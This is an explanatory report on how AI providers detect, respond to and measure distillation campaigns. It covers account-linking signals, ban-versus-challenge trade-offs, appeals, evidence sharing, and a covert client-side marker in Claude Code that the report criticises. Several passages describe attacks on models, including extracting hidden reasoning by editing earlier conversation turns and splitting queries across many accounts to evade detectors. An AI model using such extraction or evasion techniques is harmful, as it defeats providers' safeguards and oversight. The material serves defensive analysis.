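OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of classifiers, API protections and investigations into coordinated attempts. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) lists three warning signs that OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to find: users scoring the model's answers, trying to extract its reasoning, and generating large amounts of synthetic data. Developers also score answers when they test their own products, so human reviewers need to look at what else the account does.

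Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI shares technical signs of these campaigns with other providers. This could help providers link accounts that are too few to stand out at any one company.

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers compare an account's usage with the price of its subscription. If a $20 subscription produces usage worth $2,000 at API prices (illustrative figures), several people may be sharing it, or one enthusiast may be using a flat-price plan heavily. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for throughput typical of a large business.

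Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, reports two more signs from the advisory: accounts that connect from several addresses with different software, and accounts that run around the clock. Both signs describe single accounts, and Paganini warns that companies with many developers could show them for legitimate reasons.

Such signs are stronger evidence when they occur across a group of accounts the provider has linked in other ways. Suppose 2% of new accounts normally use their full allowance on the first day. In a group of 400 new accounts that share payment details, the provider would expect about eight to do so. If 60 did, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, but the accounts might belong to a company that had just signed up its staff.

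US agencies advise providers to look for links by comparing timing and behaviour across pools of accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They describe accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switches between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. SecureWorld points out that a distillation campaign is hard to distinguish from a large business customer or a benchmarking project, and that automated rules can miss campaigns or flag legitimate users.

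### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Providers can also collect information through the software on a customer's computer. In 2026, users discovered that Anthropic had been doing this secretly in Claude Code, its coding tool. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that a Reddit user found the feature in a version released on 2 April, while it-daily credits a security researcher known as Thereallo with the discovery.

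The feature applied to people who connected through a proxy. It checked whether the computer was set to either of two Chinese time zones, and whether the proxy's web address contained a Chinese domain or the name of a Chinese AI lab. Claude Code then recorded the result by changing the date format and the apostrophe in a line of text that it sent to the model. Users would not notice the difference, but Anthropic could read it. Okta's description of a system for detecting abuse in "Asian time zones" is too broad, because the feature checked for only two time zones, both Chinese.

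A transfer station may remove the technical details of a request, but it has to forward the prompt, so the marker could reach Anthropic through an account that otherwise looked ordinary.

The Reddit user called the secret collection of this data a fundamental violation of trust, especially because Claude Code can read files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic had disguised the code and left the check out of its release notes. Schmalbach, a software developer, agreed that the marker existed but called it "covert route fingerprinting" rather than proven spyware.

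Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, replied that the feature was an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. Shihipar said the team had since developed stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the feature for a while and would do so in the next release.

The marker was weak evidence of distillation, because many Chinese programmers use Claude through resellers for ordinary work. The Reddit user also argued that a skilled attacker could easily get around the check, which became even less useful once its details were public. Anthropic could have told customers that Claude Code collected time-zone and proxy information to detect abuse while keeping the exact rules secret. Some operators would have changed their settings, but honest users would have known what the tool was sending.

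### Research on detecting extraction

Early research on this problem studied models that classify pictures. An attacker who wants to copy such a model may make small changes to a few pictures and submit every version. In *PRADA* (2019), Juuti and colleagues measured how much each new picture differed from the most similar one the same customer had already sent. These differences roughly followed a bell curve for ordinary customers but not for the attacks known at the time. *PRADA* detected all of those attacks without a false alarm.

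The method examines each customer's queries separately, so an attacker could weaken it by sending different versions of a picture through different accounts. It would also be hard to apply to a chatbot, because honest customers routinely send near-duplicates. For example, a shop might use the same instructions for every email it asks a model to answer.

Some newer work tries to make copying less useful instead of finding the people who do it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how a model chooses its words so that its written reasoning is poor training material. On two sets of maths problems, models trained on this reasoning did significantly worse than models trained on ordinary output, even though the original model was equally accurate in both cases. If a provider applied the method to every customer, an attacker would gain nothing by splitting queries over many accounts. The experiments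 tested the quality of the copies, not methods for finding coordinated accounts.

OpenAI's 2026 tests measured how often automated attackers could extract hidden reasoning. When they targeted reasoning from an earlier request, the average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the 16,000 extraction requests that OpenAI saw in July would have produced 8,640 pieces of hidden reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. For reasoning from the current request, the average success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the accounts, but it doesn't stop anyone from collecting ordinary answers.

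None of these studies measured how well a provider can find a distillation campaign split over thousands of accounts. SynchroTrap was used against real campaigns of that size, but on a social network. An AI company could test its detectors by having a team run the same collection task through one account, then 100, then 10,000, mixed in with real customer traffic. It could then see how detection changed as each account's share of the work shrank.

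### Mixed traffic, shared offices and agents

Transfer stations make grouping less effective because the same accounts also serve ordinary customers. Suppose distillation would raise an account's score by 0.2 if it made up all its traffic, but it makes up only a fifth. If the score is an average over all requests, it rises by only 0.04, and the expected z for 400 independent accounts falls from 4 to 0.8. The provider would need 10,000 accounts to bring z back to 4.

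The provider can avoid some of this dilution by grouping prompts or conversations instead of accounts. Thousands of variations on one template still resemble each other, even when each account also sends unrelated requests, such as homework questions. An operator can have a model rewrite the template, but every version still has to ask for the kind of answer the developer wants. The provider could therefore compare the tasks as well as the wording, but this might also group students who have the same assignment.

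Groups of accounts are also harder to interpret because different parts of the grey market do different jobs. Accounts with similar registration details may come from one of the account farms that *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes, but serve several resellers with unrelated customers. Grouping them then identifies the farm, not an AI developer.

Legitimate routing services can produce patterns similar to those of coordinated accounts. A provider could ask each service to attach a stable code to each customer's requests, without giving the customer's name. The provider could then look for one customer using many codes, although it would have to trust the service to assign the codes honestly.

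An office can look even more like an account network. Its staff may share an internet address, a payment card, working hours and a set of approved prompts. But an ordinary company has no reason to present its employees as unrelated customers. Four hundred accounts that share a card and a prompt template are normal under one company's name, but deserve an investigation if they are under different names. Small firms are harder to judge, because employees may open personal accounts with the company card before anyone sets up a business subscription.

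Automated agents make several of the agencies' warning signs less reliable. A coding agent can work all night, repeat the same instructions and use a new account's full allowance on its first day. Many customers of the same agent software will send similar prompts. Providers therefore need to compare a suspicious group with other users of that software rather than with people typing questions into a chat page.

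Distillation that a provider has correctly identified may still be authorised. CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and some other developers offer distillation tools to business customers. In its *Issue Brief* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, also tries to avoid discouraging legitimate uses.

The line between permitted and prohibited distillation is sometimes unclear. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, says Ai2's Olmo models learned partly from closed models, and describes distillation through commercial APIs as a long-standing grey area. A classifier can detect that a customer is collecting training data, but a reviewer may need to read the customer's contract to decide whether this breaks the rules.

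## Responding without locking out legitimate users

An account that a detector flags may be a fake one set up to evade request limits, a real customer's account with a stolen session, or a legitimate account that happens to resemble one of these. These cases need different responses, and the provider often has to act before it knows which one it is dealing with.

### Responses from mild to severe

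| Response | If a thief has hijacked the account | If an operator opened the account |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the requests | Limits the damage while the provider contacts the owner | Means the operator needs more accounts |
| Send a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a code by text | Stops some thieves, and a text also alerts the owner | Stops cheap automation, but the operator can pay people to pass |
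| Ask for a fresh sign-in | Stops a thief who has only a session token | Does little, because the operator knows the password |
| Lower the limits | Reduces the loss, but the owner has less capacity too | Makes each account less useful |
| Revoke tokens and keys | Usually ends the theft | Does little, because the operator can sign in again |
| Ban the account | Locks out the victim | Works until the operator replaces the account |
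| Ban the whole network | Locks out many victims | Also removes accounts the operator holds in reserve |

The owner of a hijacked account has done nothing wrong and may already face a large bill. The provider should end every open session, cancel any keys the thief could have copied or created, and contact the owner through an email address or phone number on file before the theft. Cancelling a company's key also stops the company's own programs. If those programs always run on the same few servers, the provider can restrict the key to those servers for a day instead. That shuts out most thieves while the owner installs a new key.

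An API customer's program may run overnight with no one there to solve a CAPTCHA. The provider can instead hold the account to its usual level of use and give its administrator a few days to respond. If the provider suspects that an account is fraudulent, it can lower the account's limits while it gathers evidence, then ban the account once it is confident.

### Challenging first or banning at once

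In the earlier example with 100 million accounts, the better detector flagged about 33,750, of which 23,750 were fraudulent and 10,000 legitimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the provider sends all of them a challenge that stops 80% of the fraudulent users and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| Response | Fraudulent accounts stopped | Fraudulent accounts left | Legitimate accounts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
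| Ban every flagged account | 23,750 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Challenge every flagged account | 19,000 | 4,750 | 500 |

Banning every flagged account instead of challenging it would stop another 4,750 fraudulent accounts but block another 9,500 honest customers. About 97% of the accounts that fail the challenge are fraudulent, compared with 70% of all flagged accounts, so the provider has a much better case for suspending those that fail.

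A third of the 14,250 accounts that pass are still fraudulent. The provider could limit all of them to 50 requests a day for a few weeks. If each fraudulent account had been sending 260 a day, those that remain could send only about 4% of the network's original traffic, and most of the honest customers would never reach the cap.

A second challenge would be less efficient than the first. At the same rates, it would stop 3,800 more fraudulent accounts and 475 more legitimate ones, or eight fraudulent accounts for each legitimate one, compared with 38 in the first round. In practice it would probably do worse, since an operator who has paid people to pass one challenge can pay them again. Some legitimate users fail because they have lost a phone or can't see the images. They would fail again, so they need another way to respond.

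Providers can also check individual requests in stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a filter against attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of refusing them, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself block a legitimate user. Anthropic's newer filter against distillation also has two stages. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, that filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

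Even a filter that wrongly blocks only one request in a thousand makes too many errors to justify banning an account over one blocked request. If the errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of at least one block, but would be very unlikely to get ten. In practice the errors aren't independent, and a developer whose standard prompt happened to trigger the filter could reach ten blocks within minutes.

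### Bans and replacements

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and this activity increased markedly in the summer of 2026, OKDiario reports. When the company confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the aim as leaving distillers with less material, at a higher cost and a slower pace. It also warns that one exposed account can lead to bans on every account linked to it. Network bans are meant to have this effect, but they also mean that a mistaken link can seriously harm an innocent customer. A provider should therefore require more evidence to ban an account for its links than to lower its request limits.

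When Anthropic banned accounts, operators replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The article calls company defences triage because the developers behind the campaigns face almost no penalty. It proposes US export restrictions followed by sanctions. China's commerce ministry has rejected the US accusations as lacking any factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

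Just Security is right that bans alone don't remove the incentive, but they can make a campaign more expensive if replacement accounts are hard to get. After the July campaign, OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring of related networks, The Tribune reports. Anthropic has strengthened verification for the special programmes that operators most often exploited.

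### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The table combines the January edition and July update of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The figures cover all violations of Anthropic's rules, so evasion of request limits may account for only a small part of them.

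| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans nearly 25-fold. Anthropic's detectors may have made more mistakes as they banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. The published totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

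The 42,000 overturned bans, about 0.4% of all bans in the period, probably undercount the wrongful ones, because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal and some honest customers probably gave up or opened another account. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. That is probably far too high, because honest customers have more reason to appeal than an operator with thousands of accounts.

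In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Yobelock describes losing an account after running more than 100 automated tests of prompts for marketing copy on OpenAI's own evaluation platform. More than two weeks later, support had either ignored the user's messages or replied that the email address didn't exist, although the ban notice had arrived there. This is one person's unverified report, but automated testing could resemble distillation, because both involve sending many similar prompts and scoring the answers.

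In a useful appeal process, the service would accept messages from the address that received the ban notice, state the general reason for the ban and give the case to a new reviewer. Businesses also need a way to retrieve their data while they wait. Operators of account networks can use a model to write thousands of appeals, so reviewers should check whether appeals from linked accounts contain the same story.

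### Banning at once or watching first

A provider that bans the first accounts it finds stops some requests immediately but alerts the network's operator. If the provider watches those accounts for longer before banning them, it may find the rest of the network.

Suppose a network has 5,000 accounts that each send 26 requests a day, and the provider has identified 1,000 of them. It expects to find the other 4,000 by watching for five days. Waiting lets the known accounts send another 130,000 requests, but banning the whole network then stops an extra 104,000 a day from the accounts that were hidden. Waiting is better if those accounts would otherwise have survived for at least another 1.25 days after the five days of watching:

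extra days needed = days of watching × known accounts ÷ hidden accounts

If the provider already knew 4,000 of the 5,000 accounts, the hidden ones would have to survive for another 20 days to justify the same wait. Watching therefore makes most sense early in an investigation. The calculation also holds only if the operator can't quickly replace the network. If new accounts appear within hours, the provider gains most by learning where they come from, so that it can close that source.

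Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could follow the process from data collection to launch. Anthropic said this gave it unprecedented insight into how such campaigns work. But MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges, so watching a campaign to learn from it can also let its operator collect a lot of data.

The provider should act immediately when a victim is paying for the requests or when the answers could help someone cause serious harm. In other cases it can lower the network's request limits while it investigates, although the operator may notice and switch to another access route.

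### Making answers less useful for training

Providers can also reduce what a distiller gains from each request. OpenAI and Anthropic both withhold their models' full internal reasoning. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports the results of OpenAI's tests of how much this matters.

OpenAI had a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra do programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of a weaker model on the results, one with the full reasoning and one with only the summaries that customers see. Both copies later received some reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The scores come from two cybersecurity tests in which each model could use the maximum amount of reasoning.

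| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning clearly helped in these conditions. After reinforcement learning, the lead of the model trained this way over the one trained on summaries grew from 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points on ExploitBench but shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. When OpenAI allowed the models much less reasoning after reinforcement learning, the model trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Withholding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a developer can still learn a lot from ordinary answers.

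API customers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which they send back as a conversation continues. Distillers found that they could get the model to print the blocks' contents by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that rejects a request if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse from new accounts.

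On some models, Claude can read a block of encrypted reasoning only when the request comes from the account that created the block or a linked account. This makes bans more effective, because the operator can't move collected blocks to new accounts and extract the reasoning there.

These changes also affect honest developers, because many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, which triggers the check. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed instead of receiving an error, and Anthropic tells them which blocks it removed. The model may then use more tokens because it has to redo that reasoning. OpenAI has made a similar change in GPT-6.2, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the change can increase costs and delays and sometimes make answers worse.

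Anthropic can also make failed attempts expensive. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. If a filter blocks 99% of extraction attempts and Anthropic charges for all of them, an attacker pays for about 100 attempts to get one success. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of honest customers' requests, their average bill would rise by only about 0.1%. But the errors may fall mainly on a few developers with unusual prompts, who would pay repeatedly for answers they never received.

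The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists these charges alongside usage caps and bans as measures against persistent abusers. Anthropic reports that its new safeguards have together cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90–99%. KultureGeek points out that this figure measures extraction on Anthropic's own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic also acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system.

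### Secretly altered answers

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise providers to alter answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. An operator who receives an error knows that the provider has blocked the account, but one who receives slightly worse answers may spend weeks training on them.

If the provider flags an honest customer by mistake, that customer gets the worse answers. With the detector in the earlier example, 10,000 of the 33,750 flagged accounts would belong to legitimate customers. A programmer might put faulty code into a product, or a student might learn something false. People who know they are banned can appeal, but these customers wouldn't know to, so the provider would lose a source of information about its mistakes. The owner of a hijacked account and ordinary customers of a transfer station would also get worse answers without knowing it.

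Honest customers may also be less likely than distillers to notice secret countermeasures. The agencies say distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect them. An operator can send the same questions through a suspected account and a new one and compare the answers, or ask maths questions with known solutions. Most honest customers have only one account and no reason to run such a test.

Anthropic has faced objections to undisclosed changes in its service. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company would start telling people when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns. A provider could likewise tell suspected distillers that it is giving them shorter answers or a weaker model. This would alert actual distillers, but it would let a wrongly suspected customer complain or go elsewhere.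 A provider could also apply a measure to everyone, such as withholding the model's reasoning, so that nobody's answers depend on a mistaken suspicion. A provider that secretly alters answers should at least avoid introducing errors that could hurt someone who relies on those answers.

### Sharing evidence between companies

A campaign may look small to each company it uses. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and routing services compare activity to find campaigns spread across them. In the July case, OpenAI worked with other providers to disrupt accounts that reached its models through their services. It also shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

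Resellers are harder to include because many have no relationship with the developer. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November 2026 require prior approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for companies that build the models into features of their own apps. OpenAI can therefore act against an unapproved transfer station without first proving that any of the station's customers are distilling, and it can ask approved resellers to help investigate abuse.

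Shared indicators can expose people's private information. Internet addresses, emails and payment details may belong to a hijacking victim or a household with an infected TV box, and prompts can contain medical or business secrets. Companies can compare scrambled codes instead of the original details, but each company would hold the secret needed to recover a detail such as an internet address from its code. It is safer to share descriptions of techniques, such as an unusual instruction that appears in every prompt, and to delete personal indicators after a short time.

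Companies that share indicators of abuse can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a customer and three others ban the same person because of that flag, the four decisions may look like strong evidence even though they all rest on one judgement. Companies should include the source and date with each indicator they share, and each should look for evidence in its own records before banning anyone.

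Competition law is another difficulty. AI companies are rivals whose terms forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, so a joint decision to refuse a customer could keep a competitor out of the market. The Slop News' *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft* cites unnamed people familiar with the discussions who say AI companies are unsure what current antitrust guidance lets them share. OpenAI has recommended that developers and their partners agree on standards for enforcement. Sharing technical facts while each company decides separately whom to serve should carry less legal risk than a joint blacklist.

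### Measuring success

The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Suppose an operator keeps 5,000 accounts open by replacing each one the provider bans, at $2 each, and every account sends 26 requests a day. The table shows the effect of faster detection, excluding the operator's cost of using the model.

| Average life of an account | Bans per week | Weekly spending on accounts | Account cost per request |
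|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days | 1,000 | $2,000 | 0.2 cents |
| 7 days | 5,000 | $10,000 | 1.1 cents |
| 1 day | 35,000 | $70,000 | 7.7 cents |

If an operator keeps 5,000 accounts open by replacing each one that is banned, and each lasts seven days, the provider bans 5,000 a week. If the provider improves its detection so that each account lasts only one day, it bans 35,000 a week. But it would also ban 35,000 a week if detection stayed the same and the operator kept seven times as many accounts open. If the operator gave up, bans would fall to zero. OpenAI's higher weekly figures in the summer could therefore reflect faster detection, larger campaigns or both.

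Survival time is more informative, but providers underestimate it if they count only the accounts they have caught. A provider can get a better estimate by having a team run 100 test accounts that imitate a campaign. If the detectors catch 60 of them, the median survival time for all 100 is roughly the time it took to catch the 50th. An average over the 60 would leave out the 40 accounts that survived longest.

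Time to detection depends on the starting point used. OpenAI took about four weeks to stop the July campaign, counting from the first low-volume activity on 1 July, but four days counting from the peak. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after an operation began, but the fastest cases are a poor guide to the typical one. A provider should also count the answers the operator obtained before the ban, because a campaign can collect more in one busy day than in three quiet weeks.

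Wrongful blocks need the same attention as missed accounts. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November statement gave no rate for them. Successful appeals reveal only some wrongful blocks, so a provider should also have staff review a random sample of blocked accounts, mixed with some unflagged ones, without seeing the detector's decisions. It should report the results separately for offices, resellers, new customers and people on shared connections, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one in any of these groups.
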